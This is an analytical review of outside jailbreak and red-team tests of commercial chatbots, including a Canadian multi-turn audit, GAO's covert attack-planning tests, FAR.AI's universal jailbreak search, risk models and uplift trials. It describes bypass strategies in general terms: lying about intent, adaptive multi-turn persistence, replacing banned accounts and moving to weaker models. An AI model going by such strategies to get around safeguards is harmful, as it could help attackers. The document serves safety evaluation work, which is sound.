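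The team attacked every target three times in English and three times in French, for a total of 60 conversations with each system. The seven systems were the consumer apps of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, and the developer interfaces of the first three. Meta AI had no public developer interface at the time.

A language model graded every response using the StrongREJECT rubric, and a conversation counted as a bypass if any response scored at least 0.75. Of the 420 conversations, 145 (35%) met this threshold, though the separate rates are more useful than this overall rate.

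| Product | Developer interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | not tested | 5% |

In a policy memo about the audit, Steel and colleagues describe a "fortyfold gap between products". That figure compares Gemini's consumer app with Claude's developer interface. Among the apps alone, the widest gap is about thirteenfold, between Gemini and Meta AI. The fortyfold ratio also depends on Claude's 2% rate, which reflects a single success in 60 conversations. A second success would have halved the ratio. The 95% Wilson interval for 1 in 60 is 0.3% to 8.9%. Even at the top of that range, Claude would have been far harder to bypass than Gemini in this test.

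The apps' extra safeguards may not explain the whole difference between the two columns, because the ChatGPT app ran different models from GPT-5.3-chat, which the team tested through the developer interface. The team's free account got the smaller GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the flagship GPT-5.5 the other 7%. Steel and colleagues acknowledge that the fall from 62% to 38% could come from the safeguards, the models or both. Gemini's app also switched between two models.

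Only Claude used the same model, Haiku 4.5, on both routes. The app had four successes and the developer interface had one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so the results are not direct evidence about the larger Claude models. The team reached all three developer interfaces through a reseller, OpenRouter, which may have handled requests differently from the companies' own interfaces.

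Meta AI's rate was low because its filter stopped 87% of the conversations. The filter generally reacted to the harmless opening messages, and it sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. Three of the roughly eight remaining conversations succeeded. The filter therefore prevents bypasses partly by refusing permitted requests, and the team did not measure false refusals.

The judge graded every turn, so if it had independently produced false positives on 1% of responses, it would have counted 18% of 20-turn conversations as bypasses even if none were. False positives can't have been common with Claude's developer interface, where the judge recorded one success in nearly 1,200 responses, but the judge may have been less reliable on other models' answers. Human editors reviewed transcripts and confirmed that errors were rare, but the team did not publish an error rate.

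In 27% of the audit's 140 combinations of system, target and language, some of the repeated attempts succeeded while others failed. The share was 50% for Gemini and 35% for ChatGPT. Some of this variation came from the attacking model, which wrote new messages each time. Still, a regulator who tried each target only once could pass a product that would fail on the next attempt.

Language made little difference to the bypass rate on most systems, but on Gemini's developer interface the rate was 77% in English and 47% in French. Steel and colleagues consider this gap too large to be noise. But it is the largest of seven comparisons, each with only 30 conversations per language, and the gap on Gemini's app was only 7 points.

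Google released a new Gemini model during the audit, so the team could compare two versions through the developer interface. The overall rate of successful attacks barely changed, from 58% to 62%, but successful attacks on the self-harm targets fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those on the bullying target rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. These samples are too small for precise rates, but they show that particular risks can change greatly while the average stays steady.

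The audit also recorded whether a chatbot offered a crisis line or similar help, which a simple bypass rate does not measure. In conversations about self-harm, Claude's app did so in 11 of 12 cases and ChatGPT's in 6 of 12, while Gemini's app offered no such help in 7 of 12. Across the seven systems, 49 self-harm conversations included an offer of help, and 3 of those still ended in a bypass.

The team spent about $42 on fees for outside models, not counting staff time or the computer that ran the attacking model. At that price, testers could afford to repeat the audit whenever a company releases a new version.

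### NewsGuard's personas and the Harvard study

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tests how chatbots respond to false claims that are spreading online. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes three personas. The innocent user wants to know about a claim, the leading user already believes it and wants confirmation, and the malign actor wants material to spread it.

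Only the malign persona tests guardrails in the strict sense. A chatbot that gives an innocent user a false answer has made a factual error, perhaps because it relied on a bad website, but it has not given forbidden help. A single rate for all three personas therefore combines accuracy with resistance to misuse, and it depends on the share of prompts from each persona. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in response to 5% of innocent prompts, 20% of leading ones and 65% of malign ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 30%. If half the prompts are innocent, a quarter are leading and a quarter are malign, the rate falls to about 24%.

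Critics have called the leading and malign prompts misleading. NewsGuard replies that they are "a feature, not a bug", because real users include people with an agenda. That justifies testing all three personas, but the results for each should be reported separately. NewsGuard publishes only combined results for all the chatbots because, it says, the whole industry shares the problem. The Canadian audit measured different harms, but its results for consumer apps ranged from 5% to 67%, which suggests that an industry average can hide large differences between products.

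In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. It suggested that the network was flooding the web with falsehoods so that chatbots would absorb them. A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh et al., 2025, Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*) tested that explanation with different prompts and found that only 5% of responses supported a false claim.

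The researchers entered 13 prompts into the public versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. They coded all 416 responses by hand. Twenty-one responses supported a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini.

Five of the prompts were adapted from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. The eight added prompts cannot account for the whole gap between 33% and 5%. Even if all 21 supporting responses had come from the five NewsGuard prompts, the rate for those prompts would have been 13% (21 of 160).

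Differences in how answers were coded may explain some of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues write that NewsGuard failed to separate answers that repeated a false claim from those that flagged it as disinformation. They also criticise the company for not publishing its full prompts or coding scheme. NewsGuard generally attributes failed replications to companies updating their chatbots and to reliable reporting that appears after a false claim has spread. Both explanations are plausible, but outsiders can't work out how much each contributed without NewsGuard's prompts and responses.

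The 5% figure also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 34 responses, nearly all to narrow questions on topics that reputable outlets had barely covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite these sites mainly when they can find little else, and that deliberate manipulation is a less likely cause. They acknowledge that their sample was small and that a campaign could target such gaps on purpose. A test of the same four chatbots with more questions about obscure stories would probably have found more Pravda citations, and perhaps more support for false claims.

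## What outside tests of commercial chatbots have found

In spring 2026, undercover investigators from GAO, the congressional audit office, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four gave them information that GAO judged good enough to plan an attack. GAO's report on the tests, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is dated October 16 and became public on November 18.

### How GAO ran its covert tests

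GAO picked the four most popular platforms based on usage statistics. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios: building an explosive device to cause mass casualties, and damaging the electrical grid to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled them A to D, without revealing which letter stood for which company.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, describes how the investigators worked. They opened individual accounts under invented identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten prompts taken from academic studies, the US standards agency NIST and the research organisation MITRE, but these failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised, basing each new message on the chatbot's last answer. They ended a test when the platform produced information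 that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours without any.

The testers bypassed every platform's safeguards in less than 12 hours. GAO attributes this to "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", which it does not publish, and cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The testers posed as beginners but had studied published attacks, so 12 hours is not an estimate of how long a real beginner would need.

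If GAO had stopped after the prewritten prompts, it could have reported a bypass rate of zero for every platform. The companies may already have been blocking the exact wording of those prompts. Testing only with a fixed list of public prompts can therefore make a product look much safer than it is against someone who reads the refusals and tries something else.

GAO also did more than most testers to check the quality of the answers. The investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, and visited some of the places the chatbots had suggested. They built nothing and, for reasons of safety and time, did not check every step.

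GAO uses "viable" to mean that someone who planned an attack using the chatbot's answers could probably carry it out. Such a plan can still contain mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that the investigators found roads in the wrong place on one map, and Brinsa mentions a date on which no event was taking place at the suggested venue. An attacker could easily notice and correct some mistakes like these, so they don't refute GAO's judgment, but a "yes" in its results doesn't mean that every detail was correct.

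### What four successes can support

Each success proves that a finished product could be bypassed with all its filters in place. The four successes are weaker evidence about how often such attempts would succeed. If the platforms were equally hard to bypass, four successes in four tests would imply, with 95% confidence, that the investigators' chance of success was above 47%. For any one platform, a single success implies only that the chance was above 5%, at the same confidence level.

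The times are just as imprecise. If success was equally likely in every hour of work and the platforms were again equally hard, four successes in under 12 hours would put the average time below about 19 hours.

The tests can't be used to rank the companies, even by a reader who knows which letter stands for which platform. GAO tested each platform only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). If platform A had taken ten hours and platform C two, the difference could have come from the product, the scenario or luck. To tell which, GAO would have to test every platform on both scenarios several times. Five repeats would make 40 tests, which could take 960 hours at up to 24 working hours each. Needing that much time is a good reason to have human testers look for failures and use automated tests to estimate rates.

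The type of account tested also matters. Brinsa reports that the investigators started on free accounts and later paid for higher usage limits on Claude, Gemini and Grok. SpaceXAI, the SpaceX division that makes Grok, told GAO that it applies "unique moderation policies" to registered, paying customers in the US. The technology outlet FedScoop reported that the company treats these customers as a lower risk than free or foreign users. Grok's result may not apply to its free version, but the policy offers limited protection against an attacker who can afford a subscription.

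### Safeguards that worked too late

All four platforms responded to the investigators by refusing requests, removing content or suspending an account, so a test that measured only whether the guardrails detected anything would have given every product a perfect score.

Some of the reactions came after the investigators had their answers. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the covert account after testing ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were guardrails or errors. Suspending an account can hinder someone who still needs help, but it can't remove answers the person has already copied.

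Anthropic replied that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. Brinsa objects that layers help only if they check for different things. Suppose three layers each miss one dangerous request in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three rely on what the user claims to want, a lie that gets past one will probably get past the others, and the combined miss rate could be close to one in ten.

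The objection doesn't apply equally to every layer. A filter that blocks certain technical content whatever the reason for the request is harder to bypass by persuasion, but it will also block more legitimate users. A system that reviews a whole conversation or account may detect a project that no single message reveals. GAO's results don't show how much each layer contributed, because the investigators saw only the finished products.

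### How 3 in 325 and four in four can both be right

By Brinsa's account of OpenAI's reply to GAO, the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy expectations, although GAO had succeeded every time in the exercise.

| What is counted | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT responses that fell short of policy, by OpenAI's count | 3 of 325 | 0.9% |
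| Platforms bypassed with the prewritten prompts | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Platforms bypassed by the end of the test | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Platforms whose safeguards reacted at some point | 4 of 4 | 100% |

OpenAI's count covers only ChatGPT, so the comparable GAO result is one success in one test. The two results differ partly in their denominators. An attacker needs only one success in a conversation, and loses only time to the hundreds of refusals and harmless replies along the way.

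GAO's stopping rule also keeps the rate per response low. The investigators stopped when they had what they needed, so a long search contained many unsuccessful messages for each successful one. Suppose two testers each need three forbidden answers, and one gets them in 100 messages and the other in 600. Their rates are 3% and 0.5%, but both get the same information. The lower rate may mean that the product was harder to bypass, or that the second tester was less skilled or asked more harmless questions.

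OpenAI and GAO also judged different things. OpenAI asked whether each response met its policy, and GAO asked whether the information as a whole was enough to plan an attack. Someone could ask 40 questions whose answers are all permitted and combine the answers into something dangerous. A judge reading the whole conversation might find a bypass that would not show up in any single response.

On the summary page for *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO writes that the platforms combined existing information into viable plans in hours instead of weeks or months. If much of the help came from selecting and combining public facts, a review of single responses could easily miss it.

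In its letter, OpenAI restates its rule that models should refuse when the context suggests illicit intent, even if they could give the same information in another context. A model given a false but innocent explanation may therefore follow the rule correctly and still help an attacker. Anthropic concedes in its reply that a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Whether such an answer counts as a bypass depends on whether the judge goes by the context the model had or by the user's actual intent.

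OpenAI's 0.9% is thus a plausible measure of how often ChatGPT's individual replies broke its rules during one long attack. It doesn't contradict GAO's finding, and it is a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, and it judged responses from the spring by its current expectations.

### The other companies' replies

Anthropic told GAO that it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked. OpenAI evidently had access to at least some of the conversations, since it could count responses. Other outsiders have neither the transcripts nor the prompts.

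Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models, which Google continues to improve. SpaceXAI also pointed to continuing safety work, and all four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Google is right that the results apply to the products as they were in the spring. But only another round of covert testing could show whether the changes would stop the same investigators, because a company can block every technique that GAO used and still be vulnerable to a slightly different one.

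### Harmful answers with and without an attack

GAO's investigators tried to get past refusals. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online harm, also ran tests without trying to do so. In *Safety Not Found* (November 2026), it reported that 41% of ChatGPT's responses were harmful without bypass techniques, compared with 82% when simple ones were used.

The 41% is the failure rate without an attack. It matters most for users who are not trying to bypass the guardrails, such as a distressed teenager who can get a harmful answer just by asking directly. The 82% is a bypass rate in the usual sense, because it measures how often the guardrails fail when someone tries to get round them.

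The 41% rate of harmful responses to plain requests is also the baseline for the 82% rate under attack. The techniques added 41 percentage points, which is half of the 82%. That increase understates their effect, because they could only make a difference where the plain request had failed. If both figures cover the same requests, 59 in every 100 drew a safe response without an attack, and at least 41 of those 59 drew a harmful one under attack. The techniques therefore defeated the guardrails in at least 69% of the cases where the guardrails had stopped the plain request.

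Both percentages depend on what the Center considers harmful. A response can be harmful by its standards without breaking OpenAI's policy, so the 41% may include both guardrail failures and responses that OpenAI's rules allow but the Center thinks they shouldn't. A company would have to enforce its rules better to reduce the first kind and change the rules to reduce the second.

In late 2025, the Center and CNN tested ten chatbots with simulated teenagers in 18 scenarios. Testing ten chatbots can show that a problem extends beyond one company, but 18 scenarios are too few to rank similar products, because each scenario counts for 5.6 percentage points of a chatbot's score. If a chatbot failed in 9 of the 18, the 95% interval for its failure rate would run from 29% to 71%. Repeating the scenarios would show how consistently the chatbot behaves in each, but only new scenarios would narrow that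 interval much.

### Cisco's multi-turn tests

Attackers can also spread a request over several messages, as GAO's investigators did. Cisco, a networking company, tested such multi-turn attacks in 2026 and reported a success rate of 88%.

Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in high bypass rates, just as OpenAI has an interest in a low count for ChatGPT. Such interests don't make a figure wrong, but they are a reason to ask how the tester arrived at it.

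The success rate in a multi-turn test can depend heavily on how many conversations are tried per request. If 88% were the share of requests that succeeded at least once in five conversations, and every request was equally hard, a single conversation would have succeeded 35% of the time. With ten conversations per request, the figure would be 19%. The Canadian audit counted every conversation separately, so its rates can be compared with the 88% only if the 88% is also a rate per conversation on comparable requests.

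### Comparing the tests

The tests with the most detailed designs differ in nearly every respect that affects a bypass rate.

| Test | Requests | Attempts | Judge | Target system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's covert tests | One of two attack scenarios per platform | One adaptive search of up to 24 working hours | Investigators, with expert advice and site visits | Consumer products, some on paid accounts |
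| OpenAI's review | ChatGPT's responses | 325 responses, counted singly | OpenAI, using its current policy | ChatGPT |
| Canadian audit | Ten behaviours based on a Canadian bill | Six conversations per behaviour, each up to 20 turns | Language model with a rubric | Consumer apps and developer interfaces |
| FAR.AI's search | 360 requests about weapons and cybersecurity | Up to 1,500 combinations of known attacks | Language model with three criteria | Developer interfaces |

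Averaging results from such different tests would make no sense. But if two products rank in the same order across them, that order is unlikely to be due to the design of any one test.

The most consistent difference is between Gemini and Claude. In the Canadian audit, attacks succeeded against Gemini's app in 67% of conversations and against Claude's in 7%. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5. TechRadar's *Can top AI tools be bullied into malicious work* describes a similar result from the news site Cybernews, which tested 2025 models. Claude models did best on hate speech and Gemini Pro 2.5 did worst, often answering directly even when the harmful purpose was obvious. Because the three tests used different models, requests and methods, an unusual prompt set or a faulty judge is unlikely to explain the difference.

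Cybernews found that Claude models firmly refused to endorse stereotypes but refused less consistently when the request looked like an academic inquiry.

Gemini also tends to do worse than OpenAI's models, though the evidence is less consistent. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gray Swan's November rate for chemical weapons requests was about four times as high for Gemini 4 Neon as for GPT-6.2 Astra. In the Canadian audit, the ChatGPT app also did better than the Gemini app, but both companies' developer interfaces had a rate of 62%.

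Whether Claude or ChatGPT does better depends on the test. Claude did far better in the Canadian audit, where its developer interface had a rate of 2%, but FAR.AI could not rank either company's models above the other's. The audit tested smaller or older models than FAR.AI did, and it covered harms such as bullying and self-harm instead of weapons and hacking. UK AISI's times to jailbreak showed that companies don't protect every subject equally. A product could therefore be among the best in FAR.AI's search and do badly in the Canadian audit without either test being wrong.

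How replies are judged can also affect this comparison in the Cybernews tests. ChatGPT models often replied to hateful prompts with hedged or sociological explanations, which the testers counted as partial compliance. ChatGPT looks much worse than a model that refuses outright if partial compliance counts as a bypass, but much of that difference disappears if only full compliance counts.

There is less evidence on Grok and Meta AI. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to bypass in FAR.AI's search, but the Canadian audit did not include Grok. Meta AI had a low rate in that audit, largely because of its filter, but neither GAO nor FAR.AI tested it.

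GAO's investigators eventually succeeded on all four platforms. That is compatible with the large gaps in the other tests, because those tests limited the attacker to a set number of turns or a fixed list of techniques. FAR.AI's list of techniques produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer. But a few months earlier, GAO's investigators, who could change their approach after every refusal, got what they wanted from Claude and ChatGPT in less than 12 hours.

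## From a red-team finding to risk in deployment

A red-teamer can get a forbidden answer out of a chatbot without hurting anyone. To estimate deployed risk, meaning the expected harm from real use of a product, we also need to know how many other people would try to get the answer, what they would gain from it and what they would do with it.

### The risk chain

One way to make the estimate is to multiply seven quantities. The table shows this calculation for one kind of attack over one year, using invented figures.

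| Link in the chain | Invented value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| People who try to get help | 1,000 | 1,000 people |
| Share who persist long enough to have a real chance | 20% | 200 people |
| Chance that they succeed before the provider stops them | 17% | 34 people |
| Chance that the answer is correct | 50% | 17 people |
| Uplift: the increase in their chance of being able to carry out the attack | 2 percentage points | 0.34 more capable people |
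| Share of capable people who act | 25% | 0.085 attacks |
| Damage per attack | $10 million | $850,000 |

Uplift includes only the risk the chatbot adds, because some of these people could have managed with a search engine.

A bypass rate helps estimate only one of the seven quantities, the chance of succeeding before the provider steps in. Halving that chance would halve the expected damage, which is a good reason to measure it. But if the number of people who try could range from 100 to 10,000, the damage could be anywhere from $85,000 to $8.5 million, and testing the guardrails would not narrow that range.

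Multiplying averages also assumes that the links are independent, and they probably aren't. Someone who persists for weeks is more likely to act than someone who types a forbidden question out of curiosity. If everyone who got a correct answer were ready to act, rather than a quarter of them, the risk in the example would be four times as large.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a shorter version of the chain:

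**risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success**

An "attempt" here is a whole project in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The average covers the different amounts of time novices are willing to spend. A company would calculate the risk with and without its product on the market, and the difference is the risk the product adds.

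In this model, guardrails reduce risk by slowing the attacker down. Suppose a project needs 200 answers and the attacker can use five a day. With an unguarded model, the project would take 40 days. If bypassing the guardrails adds 20 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. The guardrails then deter only people who would have spent 40 days but not 60. A measurement in hours of expert work, such as UK AISI's, is easier to use in this calculation than a percentage.

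Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, many of them expert guesses. The model also holds the number of attempts per year fixed, so it omits people who would try only because a chatbot made the project look easy.

The number of answers an attacker needs can matter more than the bypass rate for any one of them. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) includes an illustrative model of a process with many independent and equally difficult steps. If guardrails stopped half of the remaining attackers at each of ten steps, only about one in 1,000 would complete all ten. A universal jailbreak undermines this protection, because an attack that works at one step will probably work at the next.

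### The effect of suspending accounts

Many tests leave out account suspensions, although a ban can end an attack before it succeeds. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p = 2%, and that each failure leads to a ban with probability b = 10%. On any attempt, the attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 9.8% chance of failing and losing the account. Otherwise the attacker simply tries again. The chance of succeeding before a ban is therefore:

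**p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × b) = 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 17%**

Without bans, an attacker's chance of at least one successful bypass would approach 100% as they kept trying. A best-of-K rate from a test without bans could therefore greatly overstate the chance that one account succeeds when bans are enforced.

However, attackers can open new accounts, and each one gives them another 17% chance of success. The best-of-K formula, applied to accounts instead of attempts, gives a chance of at least one success of about 60% with five accounts, 84% with ten and 96% with 17. The attacker needs 50 attempts on average whether or not the provider bans anyone, so bans only add the work of replacing about five accounts. That is easy if a new account requires only an email address, but if the provider checks identity documents, the first ban may stop the attacker.

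The result also depends on how suspicious the failed attempts look. If a skilled attacker's failed attempts resemble ordinary questions, each might lead to a ban only 1% of the time, which would raise the chance of success on one account from 17% to 67%.

Bans are more effective when the attacker needs many answers. If each of ten answers takes a fresh search, the attacker will make about 500 attempts and lose about 49 accounts. But if the method that produced the first answer works every time after that, the other nine answers take only nine more attempts.

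Clymer and colleagues suggest testing bans separately, because constant suspensions would waste the red team's time. In their main test, the system tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team finds out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the provider's identity checks. Experts then adjust the estimate to account for illegal methods that the team can't use.

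### Records of real misuse

The number of people who try is hard to measure, and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI to build offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic also found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

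Unlike red-teamers, these users apparently meant to do harm. But the 832 accounts are not a count of attackers, because Anthropic banned more accounts and analysed only those it had enough detail about. One person can also use several accounts, and a group can share one.

The largest gap is undetected misuse. If Anthropic caught half of all malicious accounts, 832 bans would imply a total of 1,664. If it caught one in twenty, the total would be 16,640. The company can't work out its detection rate from the accounts it caught, so a rise in bans could mean more attackers or better detection. Undetected accounts probably also differ from banned ones. A good bypass often looks like an ordinary conversation, so ban records may underrepresent skilled attackers.

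Case studies give more detail about what attackers do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, fraud and biological misuse. These cases show that misuse happens, but the company selected them, so they do not reliably indicate how common each kind is.

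The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* puts the cyber cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". If that is typical, AI adds to the risk mainly by letting more people attack, or the same people attack more often, and less by making each attack worse.

The Next Web also notes that only one of the cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, and that it was a case of distillation (training another model on Claude's output). Stronger guardrails may be part of the reason. But Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of the months covered, and investigators need time to uncover a campaign, so the lack of other cases is weak evidence that the guardrails helped.

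Random samples of real conversations would avoid the bias towards cases that someone has already noticed. Researchers could count the forbidden requests and how many of them the model answered. This could work well for common kinds of misuse, but serious attacks are so rare that a sample might miss them. If one conversation in a million belonged to such an attack, a sample of 100,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing none. Conversations that users volunteer for research would be even less likely to include attacks, because attackers have strong reasons to keep theirs private.

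Companies can search far more conversations than outsiders can. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable, partly to investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Even with a complete log, a reader usually can't determine whether the user was an attacker or a novelist, or what the user did after closing the chat.

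### Trials of uplift in biology

Uplift is easier to study than the number of attackers because researchers can measure it in controlled trials. They give some participants a chatbot, restrict the others to the internet, and compare the results. If the chatbot's guardrails are off, researchers can estimate how much a fully successful bypass would help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked for eight weeks on tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them could use the leading models of the time, without safety classifiers.

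Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

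These results make a very large uplift from mid-2025 models unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial can't show whether AI helps with those steps.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

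UK AISI likewise found that AI raised novices' odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus 4.7-fold. The difference from the laboratory trial is plausible, since Hong's participants, with or without AI, rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading instructions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It adds that people with some university biology training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and spot mistakes. A trial limited to novices could therefore miss the users who benefit most.

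In the study of computer-based tasks, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses, even though the models' safeguards were on. The study was closer to ordinary use than a red-team exercise is, but the participants were answering test questions. Someone who openly asked for help with a weapon might have been refused more often.

A good answer doesn't always give much uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, led by Amazon researchers, in which non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used an unreleased model from the start and another used only public tools. A third planned without the model and then revised its plans with it, so that the team could separate help with creating a plan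 from help with improving one.

Specialists rated the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some plans written with the model were rated as equivalent to expert instruction, but the team confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. For other types of attack, people with a search engine may have done well enough that the model added little, or the trial may have been unable to detect what it added. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the ratings are the specialists' predictions of whether they would succeed.

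The result also depends on what the control group may use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the AI company Reflection's new model, Beam, with a rival model, Kimi K3, instead of the internet. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus in a laboratory. The trial was small and its result was not statistically significant. Comparing with a rival model is useful for a company that wants to know what its own release will add. But if every company compares its model with the latest competitor, each release can look harmless while the total help available keeps growing.

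Even with a precise estimate of uplift, the later steps from a red-team finding to risk in deployment would remain uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future version of the laboratory trial to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This doubling is a judgment, not a measurement. Forecasters who hadn't seen the original trial's results expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, more than five times the actual share.

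### Trials of uplift in hacking

Cyberattacks need no laboratory, so a model's help can lead to harm with fewer obstacles. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested this for UK AISI with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants, about half of them with AI, tried to complete three simulated attacks from start to finish.

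AI's effect on whether people completed the attacks was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks. AI helped novices most at the beginning, perhaps by giving them basic skills or the motivation to continue. If so, chatbots may affect how long attackers persist as well as how capable they are.

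The guardrails were active in this trial. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Refusals therefore slowed people down, which supports the way Clymer and colleagues model guardrails. Someone with less at stake than a paid participant, or with something to hide, might have given up.

The results went out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, a tool that lets a model carry out computer tasks by itself, on the same challenges. Using models available in April 2026 and simple prompts with no expert knowledge, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The paper notes that nobody was defending the simulated systems and that AI also helps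 real defenders, so the drop in cost doesn't translate directly into more successful attacks.

### Moving to the weakest model

An attacker who meets a refusal can switch to another company's product. Suppose three chatbots each give a forbidden answer 1% of the time and a fourth gives it 60% of the time. Someone who tries each of them once has a 61% chance of success. That chance would fall only to 60% if the first three never gave the answer, but to 4% if the fourth matched its competitors' current 1% rate.

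An attacker's choice of model is less simple if the easiest one to bypass is also less capable. A person who gets poorer help may take longer, make more mistakes or give up. How much a leading company's guardrails protect therefore depends on how much better its model is than the best one an attacker can bypass cheaply. FAR.AI's search suggests this gap can be narrow, since Grok 4.5 cost an average of only $58 to bypass.

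Open-weight models also limit how much protection guardrails can provide. Anyone can download these models and modify them outside the developer's control, and the developer has no account to suspend. UK AISI, using external data, put them four to eight months behind the leading closed models in 2025. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an international review of AI safety, put the gap at less than a year. By these estimates, a guardrail on a leading model mostly delays access to its most advanced abilities. A delay of months can still help if defenders use it, for example, to fix software flaws that the new model can find.

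A company can't tell from its own records whether an attacker who left after one refusal gave up or went to a competitor. An attacker can also divide a project between several products, so that no company sees enough of it to become suspicious.

### Why test rates can be too high or too low

Some people think red-team results exaggerate the danger. Testers are skilled, know they won't get into trouble, and keep going because it's their job. GAO's investigators allowed themselves up to 24 working hours per platform, while most people with a passing harmful idea would probably stop much earlier. Few users want to cause serious harm, and many of those who do would fail for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as a lack of laboratory skill. The laboratory trial supports this view, since about 95% of participants failed to complete the core tasks even with unrestricted models.

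The opposite view is that tests miss much of the danger because they are small and short. Over a billion people use AI. If one in ten million seriously intended an attack, a billion users would include 100 attackers. At the 17% chance from the suspension example, about 17 of them would get an answer, and any one of them could publish the method for the rest. Attackers can also keep looking for a bypass for as long as the product exists, whereas a test ends after hours or weeks.

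Rare failures matter most when the harm could be catastrophic. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an event that kills a million people adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. A red team cannot practically rule out a chance that small, especially when it depends mostly on what people do outside the chat.

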